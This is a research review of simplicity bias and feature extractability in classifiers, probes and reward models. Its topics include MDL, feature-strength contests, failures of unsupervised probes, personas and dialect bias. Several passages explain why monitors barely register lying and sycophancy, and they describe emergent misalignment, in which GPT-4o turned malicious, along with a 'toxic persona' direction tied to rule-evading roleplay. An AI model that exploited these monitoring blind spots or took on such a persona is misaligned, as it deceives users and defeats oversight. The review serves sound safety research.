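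They measured it by *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to send the labels for a set of texts to someone who already has the texts. The sender trains a classifier on a small first block of labels and uses it to predict the next block. Each label takes −log₂ p bits to send, where p is the probability the classifier gave it. The sender then retrains on all the labels so far and moves on to a larger block. The classifier soon learns to predict an easy feature, so the later labels take almost no bits.

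Suppose a classifier predicts 1,000 binary labels from one feature. For an easy feature, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 for the first 100 labels, 0.9 for the next 100 and 0.99 for the last 800. Encoding the labels then takes about 127 bits. For a hard feature, the probability is 0.5 for the first 200 labels and 0.8 for the other 800, so encoding them takes about 458 bits. This total is the minimum description length (MDL), and a lower MDL means the feature is more extractable.

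Lovering and colleagues write t for the target, or intended, feature and s for the spurious, or competing, one. Their measure of relative extractability is

MDL(s) / MDL(t)

which is above 1 when the intended feature is easier to extract. If the hard feature in the example were the intended one, the ratio would be 127 / 458, or 0.28. The researchers did not use a probe on a fixed model. They let every weight change while measuring MDL, so their figure describes how quickly fine-tuning can learn the feature when nothing competes with it.

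Their training sets started with equal numbers of examples with both features, labelled 1, and examples with neither, labelled 0. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of these with disambiguating examples, which had only the competing feature and were labelled 0. They call this share the *s-only rate*.

The first experiment used a small network trained from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The competing feature was always the presence of the number 2, while the intended feature varied.

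| Intended feature | Meaning | MDL(t), thousands of bits | MDL(s) / MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `contains-1` | The number 1 occurs | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| `prefix-dupl` | The first two numbers match | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| `adj-dupl` | Two neighbouring numbers match | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| `first-last` | The first and last numbers match | 397.64 | 0.001 |

With `contains-1`, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples were disambiguating. With `first-last`, it kept treating the number 2 as a sign of label 1 even when a large share of the examples contradicted this.

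The extremes clearly support the point, but the measurements between them are rough. Encoding 200,000 labels with coin-flip predictions would take only 200,000 bits, so an MDL of 397,640 bits means the classifier did worse than guessing. Lovering and colleagues explain that it overfitted the small early blocks of data.

### Twenty language datasets

They then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The intended features came from three rules of English grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. The competing features included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words. In one dataset, the verb in every grammatical sentence came after a singular noun. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the competing one.

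Different combinations gave 20 datasets, each starting with 2,000 examples. For every dataset and model, the researchers found the lowest s-only rate at which the classifier's F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was above 0.99. If relative extractability matters, a higher ratio should go with a lower rate. These are the rank correlations between that rate and each measure of extractability.

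| Model | MDL(s) / MDL(t) | MDL(s) alone | MDL(t) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

Classifiers often used the intended feature when it was easier to extract than the competing one, even though both fitted every training label equally well. This is the best direct evidence so far that a property of the base model can determine which feature a classifier uses when the labels fit more than one.

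For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the competing feature's MDL predicts the outcome almost as well as the ratio does, so much of the effect seems to come from how easy the competing feature is to learn. The intended features may have been easy enough for all the pretrained models, since BERT and T5 exceeded 99% accuracy on each of them when there was no competing feature.

The way Lovering and colleagues measured MDL(t) could have inflated the correlations. They found it hard to write sentences with only the intended feature, so they estimated MDL(t) by training a classifier to separate sentences with both features from those with only the competing one. A classifier in the main experiment has to learn the same distinction from the disambiguating examples, so the predictor and the outcome overlap. If this overlap explained the results, MDL(t) alone should have predicted them well, but it was the weakest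 predictor for every model except T5.

T5 needed more disambiguating examples than the other models. Lovering and colleagues suspect this was because they gave it a new linear classification head, although it had been pretrained with text as both input and output. The same could apply to reward models, which also replace the output layer with a new head.

Lovering and colleagues say they did not show that being easy to extract causes classifiers to use a feature. Easily extracted features may differ from others in another way that makes classifiers use them. The researchers suggest first training a model on another task to make a chosen feature easier to extract, then checking whether the classifier relies on it more.

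### Why more evidence can change the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a reason why extractability and evidence should trade off. They treat a learner as if it were choosing the rule that allows the shortest description of the training labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average extra bits per label

where N is the number of examples and the extra bits measure how badly the rule predicts the labels. With little data, the cost of describing the rule dominates and a simple rule wins. As N grows, mistakes become more expensive, until a more complicated but more accurate rule pays for itself.

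Suppose the competing rule takes 127 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 458, a difference of 331. If the competing rule gives the right label a probability of only 0.01 on each example that distinguishes the two rules, each such example adds about 6.6 bits to that rule's total. Roughly 50 of them would cancel its advantage. Without any, both rules predict every label, so the competing rule keeps its advantage however large the training set becomes.

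Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, where the shape determined the label and the colour usually agreed with it. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape, as the theory predicted. The theory also implies that if a complicated feature predicts the labels better than the intended one does, the learner will switch to it given enough data. In the digit images, the complicated feature was small watermarks that take many examples to memorise.

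### The same rule under reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated Lovering and colleagues' test with a model that generates text. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and used a fixed sentiment classifier to reward it for continuing in a positive tone if the prompt contained the intended feature, and in a negative tone if it didn't.

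In one task, the intended feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the competing feature was the word "A" before it. In another, which Cruz and colleagues designed to be almost impossible, the intended feature was an even number of spaces at the start of the prompt, and the competing feature was a dash at the beginning.

Without disambiguating prompts in training, the model scored higher on prompts where the features disagreed if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. Harder features also required a larger share of disambiguating prompts in the training data: 1% for the "film" task (MDL ratio 0.65), 5% for a task based on review scores (0.57), and 50% for counting spaces (0.19).

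However, at these rates the model only stopped responding wrongly to the competing feature when it appeared alone. In most of the tasks, the model still didn't reliably respond to the intended feature alone, a case it never saw in training. It may have learned each combination of features separately. In the space-counting task, at high rates of disambiguating prompts, it even began to fail on prompts with both features, apparently because it wrote negative text whatever the prompt.

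Cruz and colleagues used small models and a few artificial features, and excluded training runs that did not reach a good policy. They trained the model that receives the reward and kept the evaluator fixed, so their results suggest that an assistant may add its own preference for extractable features to whatever its reward model has already learned.

### Whether "simple" explains anything

If people call a feature simple because networks adopt it, the claim that networks adopt simple features can never be false. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that several technical definitions of simplicity in the literature are not equivalent, so it would be easy to pick whichever one fits a result after seeing it. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the right measure of complexity may depend on the training algorithm, the architecture and the starting weights.

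Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by choosing the measure before training. Shah and colleagues counted the cuts a classifier needs, and Hermann and colleagues set the amplification themselves. Neither method works for correctness or politeness in real text, because those features have no agreed coordinates in which to count cuts.

Description length works as a measure for such features if someone can collect examples with and without them. Lovering and colleagues measured each feature separately and then predicted the outcome when the two competed. This approach is not circular, because the prediction could have failed, and for GPT-2 it was only moderately successful.

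Minimum description length (MDL) is a less satisfying explanation of why one feature wins. Because Marty and colleagues let all the weights change, their finding is effectively that the feature a model learns faster on its own also tends to win when features compete. They acknowledge that description length depends on what the learner already knows. For an evaluator, much of that knowledge comes from pretraining, so MDL could capture the influence of the corpus without showing whether the cause was frequency or something else about the text.

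The results also depend on the exact measure. When Lovering and colleagues replaced MDL with the area under the validation loss curve, which should capture the same idea, T5's correlation strengthened from −0.67 to −0.81 and BERT's weakened from −0.82 to −0.64. The correlation disappeared for the LSTM with GloVe vectors.

How easily a feature can be extracted from a model does not fully determine how the model uses it. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with different ways of computing a score from the hidden states. Probes could read style features such as word length and punctuation equally well from all of the models, yet one scoring method performed about four times as well as another. The tuning method made a similar difference to Clymer and colleagues' results on the sycophancy test.

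## Predicting which feature wins

Lovering and colleagues predicted the outcomes of 20 contests between grammatical features and simpler ones. In 2026, another group ran the same kind of contest among 37 very different features, from the language of a passage to whether it contains lies. They found that a single number for each feature, its *feature strength*, usually predicts which of two perfectly correlated features a classifier will follow.

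### Spanish code against English prose

Suppose someone wants a classifier that recognises computer code, but in the training data all the code comes with Spanish text and all the ordinary prose is in English. The labels fit "code or prose" and "Spanish or English" equally well. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and on code with English text shows which distinction it learned. In one such test, a fine-tuned model sorted the passages by language.

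They repeated this with nearly every pair of features. Some features were surface properties, such as how many figures a passage contains. Others concerned style, structure or content, such as formality, whether the passage tells a story, and whether a reply flatters the user. The rest were marks that a program added, such as the random string "xq7#Kp2v", and changes to the whole text, such as leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits ("test" becomes "t35t").

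Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could make a complete grid of four cells. The researchers trained on each grid in both pairings (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended value of both features. Both classes covered the same topics, so a model could not infer the label from the topic.

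Most of the contests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. This is probably the instruction-tuned version, since the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) adds "Base" to the names of models that are only pretrained. For each contest, the researchers made three classifiers:

- a fine-tuned model, which reads the passage and a request to put it in category X or Y, then answers with one letter
- a linear probe on the original model's activations, averaged over the whole passage
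- a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer (the *decision token*)

The fine-tuned model keeps its original output layer, so it differs from an evaluator with a new head.

### One number per feature

The researchers scored each contest between two features in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier gives to the answer one feature predicts. Suppose a classifier trained to tell Spanish code from English prose gives Spanish prose a 0.98 probability of belonging with the Spanish code, which is log-odds of 3.9 in favour of language. If it also gives English code a 0.88 probability of belonging with the English prose, the log-odds in favour of language are 2.0 for that test. Language wins by the average of the two, about 2.9.

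They then looked for strengths s that satisfy

margin of feature f over feature g ≈ s_f − s_g

for all the pairs at once, using least squares. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the expected result depending only on the difference between two players' ratings. If language had a strength of 8, code 3 and mood 1, language should beat code by 5 and mood by 7, and code should beat mood by 2. As with reward scores, adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing.

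The researchers tested the strengths by leaving out one pair of features at a time, fitting the strengths to the remaining pairs, and predicting which feature would win in the omitted pair. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The results were also highly consistent. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

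Simpler explanations did much worse at predicting the winner. Passage length scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance. A predictor based on which words occurred scored about 0.67, as expected, since Spanish and English, or code and prose, use different vocabularies.

The prediction test shows that the results fit a common scale, but not that anyone could predict the results for a new feature, because each feature in a missing pair had already been in dozens of other contests. Predicting results for a new feature would require measuring something about it before its first contest.

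### Why a longer vector wins

For probes, there is a simple candidate for that measurement. Suppose each feature shifts a passage's average activations by a fixed vector, so that a passage sits at

m + a u + b v

where m is a baseline, a is +1 for Spanish and −1 for English, and b is +1 for code and −1 for prose. The vector u is then the shift for language and v the shift for code.

In training, the Spanish code is centred on m + u + v and the English prose on m − u − v. A simple probe scores passages along the line between these two centres, which points in the direction u + v. Measured from the midpoint m, Spanish prose sits at u − v, so its score is

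(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² + u · v − v · u − |v|² = |u|² − |v|²

The middle terms cancel even if u and v are not orthogonal. English code is at v − u, so it gets the same score with the opposite sign. If u is longer than v, the probe classifies by language in both cases, grouping Spanish prose with Spanish code and English code with English prose.

If language shifts the activations by 3 and code shifts them by 2, Spanish prose scores 3² − 2² = 5 and English code scores −5. The probe sorts both by language, even though the shift from code is two thirds as large. If the shifts were 3 and 2.9, the scores would be only 0.59 and −0.59.

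The margin is a difference between two numbers, one for each feature, as the idea of feature strength requires, so a feature's strength is its squared length, up to a scaling factor. The calculation also predicts that the margin doesn't depend on how the features are paired in training. Training on Spanish prose against English code gives the direction u − v, and Spanish code then scores (u + v) · (u − v), which is again |u|² − |v|².

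This is exact only for a classifier that assigns each passage to the nearer centre. The researchers' logistic probes approximate such a classifier, and real features do not simply add. Still, the distance each feature moved the average activations matched probe strength well, even for odd features such as leetspeak and the random string. The match partly follows from how such probes work, but the distance is still useful because researchers can measure it without running a contest. It is related to extractability, but it measures the size of a feature's effect rather than how many labels a classifier needs to learn the feature.

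This account fits fine-tuning less well. The distance measured on passage averages had a rank correlation of 0.63 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.85 for the distance measured at the decision token. Planted marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the average activations would suggest.

Averaging could explain much of this difference. Suppose a random string changes the activations of 5 tokens in a passage of 150. Averaging over the passage makes the string's vector 1/30 as long as it would be if the string affected every token, and its squared length 1/900 as large. Instead of averaging, a fine-tuned model could learn to attend to those 5 tokens and carry the information to the point where it answers. The researchers suspect something like this but could not establish the cause.

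Giving each feature a single strength also fails to predict the winner for some pairs in fine-tuning. After learning from confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones, the model sorted new passages by mood, but when the moods in the training passages were swapped, it sorted by confidence. No fixed pair of strengths can produce both results. Reversing the pairing also changed the winner between sycophancy and hedging. These reversals happened mostly with features whose vectors overlapped, though many overlapping features showed none. They almost never happened with probes.

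Results were also unstable when two features had similar strengths. About 40% of these fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label, and training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature won.

### Strong and weak features

Leetspeak and the language of the passage, both of which affect nearly every word, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and the writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest.

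This order is a problem for monitoring AI systems, because the weak features are the ones a monitor most needs to detect. In one experiment, a fine-tuned classifier could learn to score either lying or emotional tone. One test passage made absurd claims in a flat tone, including that clockwork engines under the Atlantic drive the tides. The classifier labelled it "not emotional", with odds of about 270 to 1, which put it in the same class as truthful passages.

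The researchers had made every sentence of that passage false to test whether more blatant lies would help. Across 380 pairs, making the losing feature more intense moved the fine-tuned classifiers towards it by an average of 3.7 in log-odds. This reversed 58% of the near ties but none of the decisive contests. Probes moved by 0.22, and only one of their 663 contests changed winner.

Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI ranked near the bottom throughout the network. The rank of harmfulness varied more between layers, and some other features ranked very differently depending on the layer probed. Language was strong in the early and late layers and much weaker in the middle, while arguing for a thesis showed the opposite pattern.

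When the researchers fine-tuned the larger Qwen3.6-27B on the same passages, all the safety-relevant features became stronger. Harmfulness improved a lot and the others improved less, so lying and sycophancy remained weak. Probes generally improved less than fine-tuned models did.

Meaning sometimes beats surface features. In tests by Si and colleagues, GPT-3 preferred sentiment. Sentiment affects many of the words in a review, whereas a lie can look exactly like a true statement to anyone who doesn't know the facts. How much of the text a feature changes may therefore matter more than whether it concerns form or meaning.

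### From classifiers to reward models

The researchers also trained a reward model on preference pairs in which the better responses shared a style. It learned to score responses by the same features that had won in classification. In a separate check with all 37 features, they trained a head with a single numerical output, like a reward head, and largely the same features won.

They found similar results with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a text-generating model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They taught models to behave differently on two classes of passage, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other, then checked which feature triggered each behaviour. A score of +1 means the behaviour always follows the feature the classifier used, and −1 means it always follows the other feature. DPO scored +0.80 and ordinary fine-tuning +0.81,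 so the behaviour followed the classifier's feature about 90% of the time.

The reward-model and DPO tests are narrower than the main experiment because they used an earlier set of 21 features, which lacked many of the planted marks and safety-relevant features in the full set of 37. The DPO score also covers only pairs whose strengths were well separated. The rank correlation between probe and fine-tuning strengths was 0.87 on the 21 features but 0.63 on all 37, so the earlier set may make different methods look more alike than they are.

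Other evidence suggests the training objective can matter. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with DPO and a related preference method in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. The preference methods could be relatively robust to spurious cues in mathematical reasoning, while ordinary fine-tuning held up better on complex, context-heavy tasks. Both findings could be true, since two objectives may favour the same feature by different margins.

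The strengths also predict the winning feature less well when more features compete. With six correlated features, probes and fine-tuning agreed less. Real preference data has many more than two competing features, so a ranking based on pairs of features may be a poor guide to what a commercial reward model learns.

Humans designed the feature-strength experiments, but an automated AI research system carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, but give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They are most concerned about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked, so a few of the exact figures may change if the experiments were carefully repeated. The broad ranking is more believable because it reappeared with different label letters, prompt formats and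 base models.

### Rare features that win

Features don't seem to become strong by being common in pretraining text. Leetspeak is one of the strongest features, though few documents use it. Planted marks such as the string "xq7#Kp2v" must be rarer still, yet they do surprisingly well in fine-tuning. Lying is near the bottom, though false claims are common on the web. The researchers didn't count how often any feature occurs in a corpus, but leetspeak is very unlikely to be more common than falsehood.

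Rarity might even make a feature stronger. A model that has mostly read normal spelling may respond to leetspeak with very unusual activations, which would give the feature a long vector. Pretraining would then still have made leetspeak strong, by making it surprising. A strong feature is one the classifier uses to tell passages apart, whichever side gets the higher score. Its strength doesn't imply a preference for likely text, since leetspeak is very unlikely and the labels X and Y are arbitrary.

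Changing the corpus also made little difference to the ranking. On 100 pairs, the probe strengths from Qwen3-1.7B had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with those from four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a corpus of about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including trillions that earlier Qwen models generated as textbooks, instructions and code. OLMo-2-7B was trained on about four trillion tokens, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 95% of the model's main pretraining mix came from web data.

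The fine-tuning strengths varied more. Their rank correlation with those of Qwen3-1.7B was 0.92 for Qwen3-8B, 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.86 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B had the lowest correlation even though it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-1.7B and has the same pretraining data. These figures are uncertain enough that their order may be accidental, but they are not evidence that models need a shared corpus to rank features alike.

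A feature ranking that stays stable across corpora is weaker evidence against the frequency explanation than the success of rare features, because even very different corpora may agree on which features are common. For example, normal spelling outnumbers leetspeak in any large collection of text.

Different networks can also favour the same features without any pretraining. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of image network from random starting weights, on data where colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the labels perfectly. All three relied mainly on colour, and when the researchers removed colour as a cue, they relied mainly on scale. The researchers argue that networks favour cues that need shorter descriptions. They also found that networks relying on the favoured cues occupied a much larger part of the space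 of possible weights than networks relying on other cues, which would make gradient training more likely to reach one.

Frequency could still matter among features of the same kind. Merullo and colleagues compared facts with other facts, and common ones were more often represented linearly. Leetspeak and lying differ in many ways besides frequency, including how many tokens they affect, and those differences may outweigh any effect of frequency. None of the 37 features is a persona, so the experiment leaves open whether evaluators favour common types of author. It is still good evidence that a feature need not be common to be salient.

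### Probes that were meant to find knowledge

A prominent feature can take over a probe even when there are no labels for it to fit. Researchers designed CCS, the label-free method in Clymer and colleagues' comparison, to find what a model knows. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" copies of a question, its loss is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second when one of them is 0.

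Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this loss cannot identify knowledge. A probe can bring both terms to zero for every question by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana. The probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" copy and 0 for the "No" copy when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. A perfect truth probe could do no better. The proof doesn't establish whether a linear probe could express such a rule or would learn it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

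"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested label-free methods on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Adding either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random reduced the methods' accuracy on the reviews to 50%. Principal component analysis and clustering mostly separated the prompts by the added word. Many contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes identified the word with 100% accuracy, while others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

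The vector account helps to explain the result for principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data varies most. Suppose two balanced, independent features shift the data by perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 2 in either direction. The variances along them are 9 and 4, so the method picks the longer one. The squared lengths again determine which feature it finds, although it uses no labels. Farquhar and colleagues also plotted the activations and saw that the prompts separated mainly by the added word and more weakly by sentiment. This gives their term "prominent" some meaning independent of which feature the probe found.

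A more realistic distraction was a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and included her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For an instruction-tuned T5 model, the result was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice's answers only for other texts. She named each text's topic correctly unless it was about a company, when she gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies, as Alice would have, but were still fairly accurate on other topics. The other label-free methods usually gave the right answer.

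The wording of an ordinary prompt also affected the probes' accuracy. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, the probes were more accurate with Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid myths. These instructions should have made little difference if the probes had been detecting the model's knowledge directly.

Later attempts to remove the distractions have partly succeeded. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, so that a difference between groups, such as an added word, has less influence. This considerably raised the accuracy of CCS when the distraction was a random word. Canavan and colleagues ran limited tests of the method and did not think it changed their pessimistic conclusions. In their experiments on news comments, almost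 every method tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. Combining many probes helped only in some cases.

Farquhar and colleagues expect other people's beliefs to remain a problem even for better methods. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe would help a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Pretraining would then help make authors and characters easy for a probe to find. But the researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation for their Alice result. The prompt also ended with an opinion, "positive" or "negative", and the probe may only have detected whether that word matched the one attributed to Alice.

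## Evaluators that respond to who seems to be writing

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model predicts internet text better by representing what different people believe. If so, an evaluator built on such a model may score responses by who seems to have written them. If the base model has a direction in its hidden states that represents "careful professional", fine-tuning can use that one direction instead of learning dozens of separate cues.

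### Why predicting text rewards inferring its author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested this idea on an invented encyclopedia whose articles come from three types of author in equal numbers. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions its author believes but doesn't name the author. Andreas trained a small LSTM, a kind of network that predates the transformer, on 10,000 of these articles.

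A model can predict text better by inferring who wrote it. Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap. A type A author always writes A propositions, while a type O author writes them half the time. After five A propositions, type A is 32 times as likely as type O, so the probability that the next proposition comes from set A is about 0.98. A model that ignored the author would give it 0.5, and its error on that choice would be 0.69 instead of 0.02.

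A linear probe on the network's hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. If each token is one proposition, no method could do much better, because one type O author in 16 opens with five propositions from a single set. The hidden state also controlled what the network wrote. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for type A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time.

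Andreas also reviews evidence from real text. Other researchers had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, and a single neuron in it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was high or low. In another experiment, language models answered 38% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully. That figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a thoughtful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Andreas cautions that such results cover only a small part of an author's beliefs and goals, and all of them concern English.

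### From single authors to personas

No author is reliable on every topic, so a model would need to connect authors who are reliable on different topics to form a general notion of truth. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that a model can group these authors into a truthful persona by the features they share, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. The model would then infer the persona from the context and answer accordingly.

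To test this, they gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model. They trained linear probes to predict, from the hidden states for the question alone, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The best probe reached an F-score of about 65%, while a probe on the instruction before the question did no better than guessing. The probe also beat guessing in five of the six largest categories, so topic can't explain all of the result. But some questions contain a false assumption, and the probe may have detected that rather than anything about an author.

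Fine-tuning had larger effects. Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its truthfulness on the others from 39% to 74%, and a fifth of the dataset was enough for most of the gain. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions gave no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the rise. However, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could learn to answer "no" without any notion of truth. On 83 misconceptions from another source, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training still lowered it to 31%.

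Joshi and colleagues' experiment with artificial arithmetic is more informative about pretraining because they controlled the whole corpus. Each example names an agent and gives an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator has a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one corpus, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones, so there was a truthful persona to learn. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. They pretrained small transformers on each corpus, then trained probes to predict whether the model would answer truthfully. The probes did better on operators they had not been trained on when the corpus contained a truthful persona, and their results varied more when it didn't.

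The researchers also withheld one operator from some agents during pretraining. When the corpus contained a truthful persona, the model gave the true answer for a new agent who had been truthful about the other three operators, and the false answer for one who had been wrong about them. Without the persona, it gave false answers even for the most truthful new agent, because it copied the most similar agent in the corpus, who was wrong about that operator.

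These models learned a persona when several traits occurred together across authors. Joshi and colleagues did not vary how common the truthful agents were, so the experiment does not test whether frequency matters. Its data is also much simpler than real text, because a token names the agent in every example and the true and false answers are equally hard to compute.

On this account, a persona is a plausible default feature for an evaluator, for two reasons. First, it combines several cues. Suppose five cues, including spelling, vocabulary and tone, each point to the preferred response in 70% of training pairs, independently of one another. A reward model that follows one cue will be right 70% of the time, and one that follows the majority will be right 84% of the time. A reward head could learn to add up the cues itself, but it has much less to learn if one direction in the hidden state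 already summarises them. Second, an author type affects words throughout a response, as do leetspeak and language, two of the strongest features in the feature-strength experiments.

### Personas in models that generate text

The best evidence that fine-tuning can select a persona comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance.

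They looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million directions and was trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They selected the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then added each to the original model's activations. The one with the strongest effect is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a role to get around its rules. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

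Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many personas, and that fine-tuning amplifies any that make the training responses more likely. Bad car advice, for example, fits both a habit of giving bad car advice and a character who gives bad advice about everything. Reinforcement learning had the same effect, although the model received only a score for each answer and no text to copy. A reward model also learns from very little information per example, so this result makes it more plausible that a persona could guide its scoring.

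Researchers have since addressed the objection that Wang and colleagues found their personas by examining models that already misbehaved. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and tests whether they are separate from style. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variance.

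The link to the content of the corpus is less clear. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, one direction produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these directions, and found stories about villains and domination. But fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. Question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the form of the responses, or something about machine-written phrasing, matters as well as the subject. (Their documents come from an open corpus that stands in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data.)

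These findings don't establish what an evaluator will learn. A text generator keeps its output layer, so a persona immediately makes some words more likely, and amplifying it lowers the training loss. A new reward head will learn to use a persona only if the preferred and rejected responses differ in persona, and even then it may rely on other differences between them. Changing a direction and observing the output shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but not that a reward head would rely on it rather than, say, factual accuracy.

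A direct test would be to alter the persona direction inside a reward model while keeping the response fixed, and measure how much the score changes. The reward models that Puri and Prakash trained to prefer harmful medical advice would be good candidates, since they also preferred harmful advice in other fields.

### Dialect

Dialect is one of the clearest signs of who is writing. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The paper compared it with what it calls White Mainstream English.

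The study started with 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test set in which every prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. A program then translated the prompts and both responses into African American Language. It applied ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is" in "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and then ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the language had checked the rules in earlier work. They judged that the respellings preserved meaning very well, but rated their naturalness at only 3 out of 5.

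Accuracy fell for all 17 reward models, by four percentage points on average and by seven for the two worst. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Both responses in each pair were in the same variety, so a fixed penalty for dialect would have cancelled out in the difference between their scores. The lost accuracy must have another cause, perhaps that the features that make a response good are harder to extract from the translated text.

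Mire and colleagues measured the penalty separately by scoring the same response in African American Language and in mainstream English. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Most of this preference remained when the prompt was in African American Language, so training an assistant with these models would discourage it from replying in the user's dialect.

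However, the respellings include "abat" for "about" and "divusity" for "diversity", which a reward model could easily treat as typing errors. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had rewritten tweets and transcribed speech in mainstream English. Six models gave higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine gave higher scores to the African American Language versions, and two showed no clear difference. Reward models don't normally score social media posts without a prompt, so this result isn't decisive, but it makes a general penalty against the dialect much less certain. Scoring mainstream text with an equal number of random misspellings would show how much of the penalty is due to spelling.

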